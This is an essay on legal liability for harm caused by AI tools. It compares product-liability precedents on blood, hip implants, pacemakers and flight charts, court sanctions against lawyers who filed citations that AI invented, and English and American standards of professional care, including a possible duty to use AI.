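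In *Cunningham v. MacNeal Memorial Hospital* (1970), the Supreme Court of Illinois rejected a hospital's argument that it was not liable for infected blood because nobody could detect hepatitis in it. The court read comment k as covering only products that are dangerous even when pure, such as the vaccine, and the infected blood was impure. The Illinois legislature soon changed the law, and nearly every state now has a "blood shield" statute, which usually requires patients to prove negligence. Lawmakers evidently did not want blood suppliers to bear the cost of an error they could not prevent.

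Makers of AI tools would probably like to rely on comment k, but they would first have to show that they could not have made the product safer. Demir's cheap second check, which halved the number of wrong legal citations, suggests that this would often be difficult. They would also have to warn users properly, and users learn much less from a general notice that answers may contain mistakes than from an error rate for the task at hand.

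### English courts change course over hips

English judges have since moved away from Burton's approach. Anthony Wilkes received an artificial hip in 2007, and three years later its steel stem snapped while he was walking. DePuy, the manufacturer, had sold nearly 133,000 stems of this type and knew of 26 fractures, or about 0.02%. (The judgment gives 0.195%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) In *Wilkes v DePuy International Limited*, Hickinbottom (2016) held that the stem was not defective.

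He rejected Burton's division of products into standard and non-standard because the legislation does not mention it. He thought a judge should instead consider all the relevant circumstances, which can include a product's benefits and how easily the maker could have reduced the risk. Cost may matter too, he thought, since nobody calls an ordinary car defective for lacking bullet-proof glass. On expectations, he used an example from DePuy's barrister, in which spinal surgery leaves one patient in a hundred paralysed however well the surgeon operates. No patient expects to be paralysed, but a patient who knew of the risk is not *entitled* to expect that it won't happen to him.

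Mr Wilkes's claim failed mainly because of three findings. Regulators had approved the stem, which had passed a fatigue test twice as long as the standard required and under a heavier load. The leaflet supplied to surgeons warned that stems can break. The design changes his engineer proposed, such as a thicker neck, might have had drawbacks, including the removal of more bone. Hickinbottom did not treat approval or warnings as a complete defence, but he called the approval powerful evidence of adequate safety.

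He accepted part of Burton's reasoning. He thought that if an individual item falls outside the maker's own specification, the benefits of a properly made one would probably carry little weight. An infected bag of blood might therefore still be defective. *One Step Forward and Two Steps Back in Product Liability* (2017) criticizes his open-ended test for giving little guidance on when a product is defective.

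The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Colin Gee and others -v- Depuy International Limited* (2018) summarises a case in which 312 people sued over artificial hips with a metal ball in a metal socket. These hips shed tiny particles as they wear, and some patients' immune systems react badly. The claimants' main argument was that this tendency was itself the defect. In the full judgment, published by The National Archives, the judge rejected this argument because every artificial hip sheds debris and will fail if the patient lives long enough, so all of them would be defective.

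The claimants' alternative argument was that the metal hips failed abnormally often. They had to show that a metal hip was materially more likely than a comparable product to fail within ten years, and after a four-month trial they had not. The UK Supreme Court also dismissed a claim over a metal hip in *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics* (2022), again because the statistics did not prove that it was less safe than the alternatives.

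The judge in the *Gee* litigation also held that a product must meet the standard of safety that applied when it first went on sale, but that a court may use everything learned since to decide whether it did. By analogy, an AI tool released in 2024 would have to be as safe as people were entitled to expect in 2024, but claimants could rely on error rates measured in 2026.

Under the approach in the English hip cases, a maker whose product fails about as often as its rivals' will usually owe nothing to the people it injures. Burton's approach would have compensated every patient who received an infected bag. The hip cases therefore leave open much of the liability gap that Burton's ruling would have closed.

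### When a raised failure rate is the defect

The EU Court of Justice, which interprets the same directive, has shown how a failure rate can help claimants. EU Law Radar's *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH* describes two German patients whose type of pacemaker had a significantly increased risk of premature failure. In 2005 the company warned doctors that a seal might slowly degrade, draining the battery early, and advised them to consider replacing the devices (Reuters' *EU court rules Boston Scientific must pay pacemaker replacement surgery* (2015)). Health insurers sued for the cost of the replacement operations without proving that either patient's pacemaker had the fault.

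In *Boston Scientific*, the EU Court of Justice held that if products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may treat any one of them as defective without proof that the particular item is faulty, as In Principle's *New criterion for evaluating product safety* reports. It found the defect in the product's "abnormal potential for damage", a concept that *European Product Liability after Boston Scientific* examines in detail.

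The claimants in the *Gee* litigation relied on this ruling. DePuy replied that an ordinary risk of normal use is different from an abnormal one, and the judge rejected the claimants' reading. The ruling is therefore useful in AI cases only when a tool errs unusually often. If one version of a scan reader misses far more tumours than it should, for example after a faulty update, a claimant could argue that every copy of that version is defective.

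A raised rate still leaves the problem of proving what would have happened to a particular person. Suppose comparable tools miss 5% of tumours and this one misses 8%, and suppose the better tools catch everything this one catches. Out of every eight patients it misses, five would have been missed anyway. Each patient therefore has only a three in eight chance, or 37.5%, of having been harmed by the tool's inferiority. English civil courts normally require more than 50%. If *r*₀ is the normal miss rate and *r*₁ the tool's rate, a patient with no other evidence needs

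(*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *r*₁ > ½, which means *r*₁ > 2*r*₀.

If this tool misses 10% of tumours or fewer, a court could find it defective and still award nothing to the patients whose tumours it missed. In *Wilkes*, DePuy similarly argued that the claimant must show that the defect had more than doubled the risk. The claimant's barrister answered that a material contribution should be enough, and the judge, Hickinbottom, left the point undecided. A patient can avoid the problem by running her scan through a better tool and showing that it finds the tumour.

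The pacemaker patients did not face this difficulty, because they claimed for the replacement surgery, which the raised risk itself had made necessary. The closest equivalent for AI might be the cost of having doctors reread scans that a faulty version had cleared.

### Whether wrong information is a product

Blood, hip implants and pacemakers are physical objects, and the harm they cause is physical. AI advice is information, which courts have usually excluded from product liability.

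*Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) is the main exception. A Bonanza Air Lines plane crashed on its approach to Las Vegas in 1964, and the litigation concerned a chart that Jeppesen had published for pilots. The chart showed the approach from above and from the side, in two drawings that appeared to use the same scale, although one covered fifteen miles and the other three. All the printed figures were correct, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted that the chart was a defective product because its drawings, which pilots rely on for quick information, were misleading. Four years later, in *Brocklesby v. United States*, the same court upheld strict liability against Jeppesen for a chart that accurately reproduced a faulty government procedure.

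In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) the Ninth Circuit refused to extend this rule to a book. Two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms, and both needed liver transplants after eating them. The judges held that product liability covers physical things, not the ideas in a book, and they feared that strict liability would discourage authors from sharing what they know. They considered flight charts technical tools, like a compass, and the mushroom guide more like a book on how to use a compass. They added that software might count as a product if it failed to do what its designers intended. The negligence claim also failed, because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of the books it publishes.

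AI tools do not fit neatly on either side of this line. Software that marks a scan "clear" is close to a flight chart, because a specialist uses it to make one technical decision. A chatbot that explains which mushrooms are safe produces something much like a page of the encyclopedia. But the comparison with a publisher is weaker, at least for the negligence claim, because Putnam only distributed a book that other people wrote, while the chatbot's maker built the system that composes the answer.

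The EU Court drew a similar line in its *KRONE* judgment (2021). An Austrian newspaper column recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and its accuracy had nothing to do with the properties of the printed paper. The reader could still sue for carelessness under national law. It is less clear how this reasoning applies to an AI tool, since giving advice may be its only function and the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive now expressly covers software.

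Purely financial loss is harder still to recover. In *Daniel v. Dow Jones* (1987), a subscriber to a computerised news service read a report that gave a Canadian company's prices without labelling them as Canadian dollars. He lost money on his investment and sued for negligence. The New York court dismissed the claim because he, like a newspaper buyer, had no special relationship with the publisher. If the publisher owed him a duty, it would owe one to every reader. A chatbot user who enters her income, debts and retirement plans and asks what to do with her savings has a better argument that the answer was meant for her alone. She would still need to persuade a court that the chatbot's maker had taken on responsibility for the answer.

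## The view that professionals must check every output

A professional who signs a document takes responsibility for its contents, so a court can hold her responsible without deciding whether the maker of her AI tool is responsible too. The strictest view of professional duty therefore requires her to check every output of a tool known to invent things. Court filings are the main example, partly because it is easy to prove that a cited case doesn't exist.

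### The English rulings

The leading English ruling is the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), which dealt with two lawsuits. In the first, lawyers challenging a council's housing decision cited five cases that did not exist. In the second, a man claiming nearly £89.4 million over a financing agreement submitted 45 citations, 18 of them to non-existent cases, according to Irwin Mitchell's *AI and Professional Negligence* (2025). He admitted that he had used AI tools for research and had believed the results. The judges referred the lawyers in both cases to their regulators.

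Dame Victoria Sharp, the senior judge, held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check it against authoritative sources before they advise a client or address a court. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on AI research done by others, just as a solicitor answers for a trainee's work. Existing rules supported this result. The solicitors' conduct code in England and Wales forbids solicitors to mislead a court or to make submissions that are not properly arguable. It also requires competent service and keeps solicitors accountable for work others do on their behalf.

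In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), the law firm Pinsent Masons sent the High Court a letter containing a rule that an AI program had invented, an error that a few minutes of checking would have caught. The firm had made a routine, unopposed application to replace an insolvency practitioner, and the judge asked what power he had to release the outgoing one from liability. A junior solicitor put the question to an AI program that the firm was trying out. It produced the text of a "rule 12.37(5)" that gave the court this power, but the real rule 12.37(5) is about who may apply. The program's answers repeatedly included a warning to check the wording on the government's legislation website. The solicitor sent the invented text to two supervisors, one of them a partner with more than 25 years' experience. Neither knew that it came from an AI program, and neither looked up the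 rule.

The judge looked up the rule and asked where the words came from. The junior solicitor then used the program to draft a second letter, which presented the invented rule as a "summary conclusion" drawn from real ones. The judge publicly admonished the firm and both supervisors, who accepted that the letters were misleading. He considered contempt proceedings against the junior solicitor but thought them disproportionate because the evidence suggested carelessness more than dishonesty. The firm reported itself to the solicitors' regulator.

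Immigration judges had already taken a strict view of supervision in the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). In one matter, an adviser had cited a Court of Appeal case called *Horleston*, which does not exist, and guessed that he had clicked on Google's AI mode by accident. When the judges asked Google's AI about the case, they got different panels of judges depending on how they phrased the question. In the other matter, a solicitor blamed his brother, a junior caseworker, for false citations in a claim that the solicitor had put his own name to. The judges thought a supervisor who lets such errors through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check his own work, because the supervisor also fails to train the junior. It made no difference to them whether the errors came from a trainee or from ChatGPT.

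The tribunal has since changed its claim form for judicial review. Lawyers must now confirm, in a signed statement of truth, that every authority they cite exists, that a reader can find it at the citation given, and that it supports the point they cite it for. A lawyer who signs this statement when a citation is false should normally expect to be referred to the regulator.

### American rules and penalties

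The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, applies lawyers' existing ethical duties to generative AI. Such opinions are advisory, though state regulators often follow them. Under Opinion 512, a firm's managers must set clear policies on AI use. The amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", according to a passage quoted by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. As written, this standard for checking is milder than *Ayinde*, because a lawyer could use it to defend light checking of low-stakes work from a reliable tool.

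Lawyers have much less discretion about checking court filings. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her position. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 ChatGPT case, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and wrote that a fake opinion is not "existing law" (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Marshall Dennehey's *Legal Updates for Lawyers' Professional Liability* (2026) quotes another court, which called it "a fundamental duty of all attorneys" to read the authorities they cite and confirm that they support the point. Some courts want lawyers to confirm this in writing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one state amended its rules to require filers to verify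 that their authorities exist and are accurately cited. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate about AI use but decided against it.

Using a specialist tool does not relax the duty to check. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a research assistant from Westlaw. The Sixth Circuit said the risk remains even when trusted legal publishers stand behind the product. The duty also applies when a lawyer denies using AI. In December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court considered a criminal appeal brief that cited two fictitious cases. The brief's author said nobody had used generative AI to write that section. The court did not decide where the cases came from. It struck them out, referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel and repeated that lawyers must verify citations whether or not they use AI, according to Newsroom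 America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026).

The size of the penalty depends heavily on what the lawyer does after someone notices. Vaquill describes three of the main rulings:

| Case | Penalty | What the court thought of the response |
|---|---|---|
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, federal court in Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204, the largest involving a US lawyer by October 2026 | The lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims that relied on them, which the court called a cover-up |
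| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | $2,500 | The court would probably have imposed less if the lawyer had been more forthcoming |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from practice before the court | Prompt disclosure and an apology might have reduced the sanctions |

In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules with one brief but fined only two of them, $3,000 each. The third was local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute but still accepted responsibility, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Courts therefore apply the strict view when deciding whether lawyers breached their duty, but are more forgiving when setting the punishment. In most of these rulings the lawyers had barely checked at all, so the rulings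 offer little guidance on a lawyer who checked carefully and still missed an error.

### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin's database of AI hallucinations in court had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, along with a few where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Not every entry involves a sanction, and many of the people listed are not lawyers.

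In October 2026, Vaquill attributed 885 of the 1,492 American entries to people representing themselves and 587 to lawyers. Lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Only 116 of the 587 recorded a professional sanction. Among the 158 entries that listed more than one dollar in fines or awards of legal fees, the median was $3,000.

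England has far fewer. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 confirmed or suspected cases across the UK by October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 judgments from England and Wales in 2026 that mentioned undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools.

The worldwide number of cases may have peaked. Charlotin told Robert that he had logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. The latest figures will probably rise as he finds more decisions, but the trend was already downward. He mainly credits better AI models and tools, not more careful lawyers, and he doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem overall. If he is right about the cause, the case for checking every output weakens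 as the tools improve, unless it rests on something other than the error rate.

### Why a sanction is not a malpractice claim

A judge can impose a sanction to protect the court even if the client lost nothing, but a malpractice claim, like any negligence claim, requires a loss caused by the breach. Irwin Mitchell thinks that failing to verify AI research may well breach the standard of care. Loss and causation are harder to prove. In *Cork v Smith*, the former clients of the firm at fault still got the substance of the order they wanted, and the firm paid their extra costs. Gatehouse Chambers' *The Ghost in the Machine* (2026) calls the breach egregious but accepts that it did little financial damage.

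Even when a lawsuit goes badly, it can be hard to prove that the lawyer's error caused the loss. Charlotin pointed out in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that some lawyers still win despite their hallucinations, because they were right on the merits. Conversely, a client with a hopeless case loses nothing when her lawyer cites imaginary support for it. An American client usually has to prove that she would have won with a competent lawyer, while English courts compensate for losing a real chance of winning. If a lawyer's blunder destroyed a £100,000 claim that had a 40% chance of success, the client could recover about £40,000 in England but nothing under the American rule.

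AI errors can cause serious losses. A federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction for false AI citations and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). A client who loses a claim this way has some of what a malpractice suit requires. In Michigan, a patient suing a hospital failed to get a new trial, and the appeal court sanctioned the patient's lawyer for citing hallucinated precedents (Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Attorney's AI Use Results in Sanctions by Appeals Court* (2026)). To recover from that lawyer, the patient would have to show that a brief without the hallucinated precedents would have won the new trial.

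Malpractice suits over AI errors are much harder to find than sanctions. In July 2026, Gatehouse Chambers' *AI Hallucinations and Professional Liability* (2026) still described clients' claims as the next wave of litigation and predicted that they would allege familiar failures, such as poor supervision and unchecked authorities. In the nearest American example, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer in November 2026 who had been dishonest about four hallucinated cases. She owed more than $647,000 in judgments, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). Those judgments arose from neglected clients and incompetent work as well as false statements to courts, so they don't show how much the invented cases cost anyone.

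The shortage likely has several causes. Most of the Americans in Charlotin's database had no lawyer to sue. Firms have good reason to compensate clients privately, and claims take time to reach a court. The most important reason may be that an invented case is the error a judge or opponent is most likely to catch, often before it has done the client much harm. Hicks warns of arguments that quietly hurt the client. A database search won't expose a bad argument, so it can lose a case without producing a sanction. A drafting error in a contract may cause no harm until the parties have a dispute years later.

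A firm that has to pay might try to recover part of the money from the tool's maker. Gatehouse Chambers thinks this could work if the facts were only modestly different from those of *Cork v Smith*. In that case, the maker could have pointed to the program's repeated warnings to check the rule. Such companies' contracts also usually limit their liability heavily.

### When a check is worth its cost

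Suppose checking a citation takes $40 of a lawyer's time, and a wrong one that gets through costs the client $20,000. If 2% of the tool's citations are wrong, the expected loss from leaving one unchecked is 0.02 × $20,000 = $400. This is well above the $40 cost of checking, so the check is justified under the Hand formula. If only 0.1% are wrong, the expected loss is $20 and the formula doesn't require the check. The break-even error rate is $40 / $20,000 = 0.2%. Court rules require the check at either error rate.

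One explanation is that the client's $20,000 leaves out other people's losses. The Upper Tribunal complained that a false citation sends the judge on a "fool's errand" and takes time from other cases. Opponents pay their own lawyers to look for the missing authority. AFP reported that Judge Linda Kevins of New York also pointed to the harm to judges whose names appear on bogus opinions. At a 0.1% error rate, these losses would have to add another $20,000 per error to justify the $40 check. *Couvrette* suggests that they sometimes could. The median American award is $3,000, so they probably don't in an ordinary case, although such awards leave out the court's own time.

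A better explanation is that the judge has no way of knowing that the rate is 0.1%. The rate varies with the tool and the question, as Demir's tests showed, and in 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, the database lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". If the duty depended on the error rate, a judge who found a fake case would have to hear evidence about the software before deciding whether the lawyer should have looked the case up, which a flat rule makes unnecessary.

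On the third explanation, the duty to check is a matter of honesty, so it does not depend on error rates or on weighing costs against benefits. A lawyer who cites a case is telling the court that it exists and supports her argument. If she has not checked, she has no basis for saying so, even if her tool is right 999 times in 1,000. Dame Victoria Sharp made a similar point in *Ayinde*, where she endorsed another judge's remark that courts must be able to rely "without question" on the integrity of those who appear before them.

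This is the strict view's best argument, but it is weaker outside the courtroom. Sharp's rule covers advice to clients as well as court filings, and the Hand arithmetic is a much stronger objection for advice because the person who bears the risk can agree to it. A client who wants a quick view on a small contract might reasonably accept a 0.1% risk in return for a lower bill, as long as she knows about it.

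The $40 figure also covers two different checks. Finding out whether a case exists takes moments, and the Free Law Project, where Hicks works, offers free tools for it. If that check costs $2, it is worth doing at any error rate above 0.01%. Reading the case to see whether it supports the argument takes longer, but it is still necessary because lawyers also cite real authorities for things they do not support. As with the second radiologist, a less reliable check is harder to justify. If lawyers miss half of the errors they check for, the break-even error rate for the $40 check doubles to 0.4%.

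### Whether checking cancels the time saved

A lawyer who checks every output can still save time by using AI, although the usual objection is that she might as well do the work herself. If she spends six minutes on each citation, which costs $40 at $400 an hour, a brief with 30 citations takes three hours to check. If the AI replaced eight hours of research and drafting, she still saves about five. She would have had to read those cases without AI too. Most of the saving comes from finding authorities and writing the first draft, which the AI still does.

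Skipping the check can also waste time. The judge in *Cork v Smith* thought the junior solicitor could have avoided much of a 59-page conversation with the AI program by looking up any of the provisions the program mentioned. The firm then had to supply three witness statements, a senior barrister and new solicitors for its clients.

The objection is much stronger when checking an answer means doing the whole task again. In large lawsuits, lawyers use software to search documents for those they must show the other side. If a lawyer then had to read every document the software rejected, the software would save almost no work. Sharp called this kind of search a useful application of AI in the same judgment that required lawyers to check their research against authoritative sources. She limited that duty to legal research, and asked for "an appropriate degree of oversight" of AI in general.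 The Upper Tribunal also praised the software used for document searches. Even the judges who laid down the strict rule do not seem to apply it to every output.

The barristers at Gatehouse Chambers allow one exception. They think a professional who relies on an unchecked output is likely to avoid a finding of negligence only if nobody can verify the output independently and it was reasonable, under the Bolam test, to trust the tool. They know of no legal AI that meets the first condition, and they would apply the same reasoning to accountants and surveyors. The exception would be little use to a hospital with a skin-lesion tool like DERM, because a dermatologist can verify each all-clear by examining the patient. The hospital would have to pay for both the examination and the software meant to replace it.

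## The view that professionals must use AI with reasonable care

On a milder view, professionals are liable for using AI carelessly, but not for every error an AI tool makes. The fullest version is the *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on 7 July 2026. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, chairs the taskforce, and six barristers wrote the statement, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement does not bind the courts, but the taskforce says English judges have directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports.

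### Choosing, understanding and overseeing a tool

The taskforce treats AI like any other tool. A professional must do what a competent member of her profession would do with it, and judges will rely on expert witnesses and professional guidance to find out what that is. The taskforce describes the standard as "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific" (quoted by Clyde & Co). Mandagere (2026) writes in *You could be liable for not using AI* that a court will often need to examine which system the professional deployed and tested, whether she took reasonable steps to select it, and whether she should have used AI at all.

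A professional can be careless before the tool produces anything. The taskforce's examples include using a system for client work without investigating it first, especially if it is new or comes from an untested provider. Someone must also have tested it enough to show that it suits the task. She must be able to explain to a client, at least in broad terms, how it works. If she can't, a claimant can argue that she could not have used it with reasonable care. Telling the client that she is using AI does not excuse careless use.

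Once an AI tool is in use, a professional must oversee its outputs. The taskforce treats this duty as broader than the one in *Ayinde* to check legal research. The taskforce's examples of poor oversight include passing on an answer without reviewing it and ignoring the risk of errors or biases in the system. It thinks an auditor may have to use AI to look for fraud among a very large number of similar transactions, which people could not in practice review one by one. A duty to check every output would rule this out. The auditor could still oversee the tool by, for example, adding invented frauds to the data and counting how many it finds.

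The radiologist in the opening case would probably meet this standard, but the solicitors in *Cork v Smith* would not, because the program's output had included an instruction to check the rule.

In a Sydney lecture, *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2026) told lawyers and judges that nobody should use an AI tool's work in the legal process unless a human has checked it. He added that lawyers who let false material through under their names deserve the sanctions they get. Vos, who chairs the taskforce, therefore accepts the strict view for court documents, while the taskforce applies ordinary reasonable care to professional work in general.

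Some errors are too subtle for a careful professional to notice. The taskforce suggests that the developer of software that reads scans may then owe the patient a duty of its own, if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, that radiologists would struggle to detect them, and that the errors would cause harm.

### When not using AI is careless

The taskforce also thinks that a professional can be negligent by not using AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists the taskforce's three examples: the auditor, a solicitor who does not advise a client to consider AI for reviewing a large volume of documents, and a radiologist who does not use a system that is extremely effective at finding cancerous tumours and available at a reasonable cost.

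The reasonable care standard is much older than AI. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had predicted the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Only one tug line had fitted its boats with radios, so the owners could argue that they had followed common practice. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway, writing that a whole calling may lag behind in adopting new devices. A receiver was cheap, and the captains would have taken shelter if they had heard the forecast.

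In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington applied the same reasoning to doctors. Barbara Helling's ophthalmologists had treated her for years without measuring the pressure in her eyes, and at 32 she learned that she had glaucoma and had lost much of her sight. Experts on both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

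The Hand formula supports the court if the test really is that good. At a hypothetical $10 per test, testing 25,000 people to prevent one case of blindness would cost $250,000, which is arguably worth it. But that calculation leaves out false alarms, and if even 1% of healthy patients got one, there would be about 250 for each real case. Washington's legislature passed a statute in 1975 to restore the professional standard, though the state's Supreme Court later held that the *Helling* rule had survived it. Few courts elsewhere have followed *Helling*.

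English judges have a narrower way to reach the same result. In *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), a general practitioner did not send a man with a head injury back to hospital, where doctors could have scanned him for bleeding. The chance of a bleed was small, but the consequences were disastrous. The judge found that leaving him at home was not logically defensible, even if other doctors would have done the same, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) treats the case as evidence that courts will examine a failure to use available diagnostic technology.

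The taskforce's radiologist is therefore liable only if no responsible body of radiologists works without the tool, or if working without it is illogical. The example also assumes that the radiologist could have bought the tool, but in an NHS hospital the trust usually makes that decision, so a claim for not having it would more naturally be against the trust.

The burden of adopting AI is also harder to estimate than the example suggests. A commentator in the Law Gazette objected that the taskforce had counted only the cost of buying the system and left out hidden burdens such as the loss of human skills. Berz points out that NHS guidance sets 29 compliance steps for adopting AI, 20 of them legally necessary. Adoption was simpler in *Helling*, where the doctors already had the instrument, and in *The T.J. Hooper*, where the owners only had to buy a radio.

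### Proving that carelessness caused the harm

A patient who complains that her doctor did not use AI must prove that the AI would have helped. Suppose radiologists miss 15 of every 100 tumours and the tool they didn't use misses 5. Even if the radiologists also miss all 5 of those, the tool would have caught the other 10 of their 15, or 67%, which is above the 50% threshold. If the tool misses 10 of every 100, it might have caught as few as 5 of the 15, and the patient needs other evidence. As with the hip implants, statistics alone are enough only if one rate is more than double the other, so here the radiologists' miss rate must be more than double the tool's.

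Berz doubts that courts should rely on such averages at all. A tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the one the patient saw, and judges have been reluctant to accept statistics in place of proof about an individual. For a scan, a better method is to run the stored image through the version of the tool available at the time. The taskforce expects experts to fill some gaps in the evidence with such experiments. Chatbots are harder to test because their answers vary between attempts and makers withdraw old versions. If the relevant version still exists, an expert could ask it the same question a hundred times and count the correct answers.

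Missing records can also help the claimant. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had failed in its duty to measure noise levels on its ships, so the Court of Appeal judged a deaf employee's evidence generously. The taskforce suggests that courts may do the same if a developer should have recorded a system's inputs, or a professional should have written down why she trusted an output, but did not. Clyde & Co therefore advises clinicians who use chatbots to record why they chose the tool, what they asked it and why they agreed with the answer. However, Berz cites a High Court case after *Keefe* in which the judge drew no inference from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it.

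Another doctrine that might help when nobody can explain an AI system's output comes from *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002). Workers had developed an asbestos cancer, and there was no scientific way to identify which employer's asbestos had caused it. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. The taskforce thinks a court might take a similar approach to AI because it is opaque. This looks optimistic, because, as Berz notes, the Supreme Court has since confined *Fairchild* narrowly.

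The second doctrine, material contribution, applies where several careless parties contribute to one harm and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce saw "no reason in principle" not to use it for AI. It could help a patient harmed by the combined carelessness of an AI developer, a hospital and a doctor.

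Defendants might argue that the AI made its own decision and so broke the chain of causation. The taskforce compares AI with a child, whose limited independence does not usually excuse a careless adult. But a person who follows AI advice despite knowing that it is dangerous may receive lower damages. The taskforce's example is a driver who follows an AI system's route even though she knows it is hazardous.

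### Following and rejecting advice in medicine

In the United States, the best-known analysis of doctors' liability is *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen. They predicted the legal outcome in eight kinds of case, sorted by whether the AI recommended standard care, whether its advice was right, and whether the doctor followed it.

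| The AI's advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, and right | No injury | Injury, liable |
| Standard care, but wrong | Injury, not liable | No injury |
| Non-standard care, and right | No injury | Injury, not liable |
| Non-standard care, but wrong | Injury, liable | No injury |

The doctor is liable in only two cases, and in both she departed from standard care and the patient was hurt. Whether she followed the AI's advice makes no difference by itself. Price, Gerke and Cohen concluded that the safest use of medical AI, in terms of liability, is to confirm what the doctor already planned to do. This is uncomfortable because a tool that only confirms existing practice can't improve it. Other researchers have since tested the predictions on mock jurors.

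A duty to use AI would matter in the third row. Under the grid, a doctor who rejects unusual but correct advice is not liable, because her colleagues would have rejected it too. Once a tool is good enough, she would be liable under the taskforce's reasoning. The American Law Institute's 2024 standard of care also weakens any defence based on custom. The grid fits treatment better than diagnosis, because a scan result of "clear" does not recommend standard or non-standard care. A radiologist who acts on that result is probably closest to the second row.

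Lawyers disagree about how much a tool's accuracy should count. Berz quotes American scholars who predicted that malpractice law would require doctors to use diagnostic machines once they were demonstrably superior. She thinks accuracy is not enough, mainly because a doctor needs some way to tell whether the system suits a particular patient, and because a tool that is better on average may be worse for patients under-represented in its training data.

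She would recognise a duty to use a tool only if regulators have approved it, its makers have disclosed enough about its data and limits, and a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the NHS, has endorsed it. A doctor who did not use such a tool would have to give a reason, such as the tool being unavailable, the patient falling outside its intended scope or the patient refusing. Unease about AI would not be enough. Doctors would not have to follow a particular result unless they could understand in clinical terms why the tool gave it.

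This is more workable than asking each doctor to evaluate software, but the last condition is demanding. Doctors rely on laboratory tests and drugs without being able to explain every result or effect. If a tool with an excellent record gives no reasons, the condition protects a doctor who ignores its advice, even if following it would have saved the patient.

In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised that a doctor who chooses to use AI is responsible for how she responds to its recommendations. If she follows one, she should be able to justify doing so with evidence, and if she departs from one, she should document why. Following the AI without any rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. The boards can discipline a doctor for this, but a malpractice claim would fail because nobody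 was harmed.

Under a 2016 US statute, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. Another excludes software that analyses medical images, so the tool in the opening case would be a regulated device. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its guidance, saying it did not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

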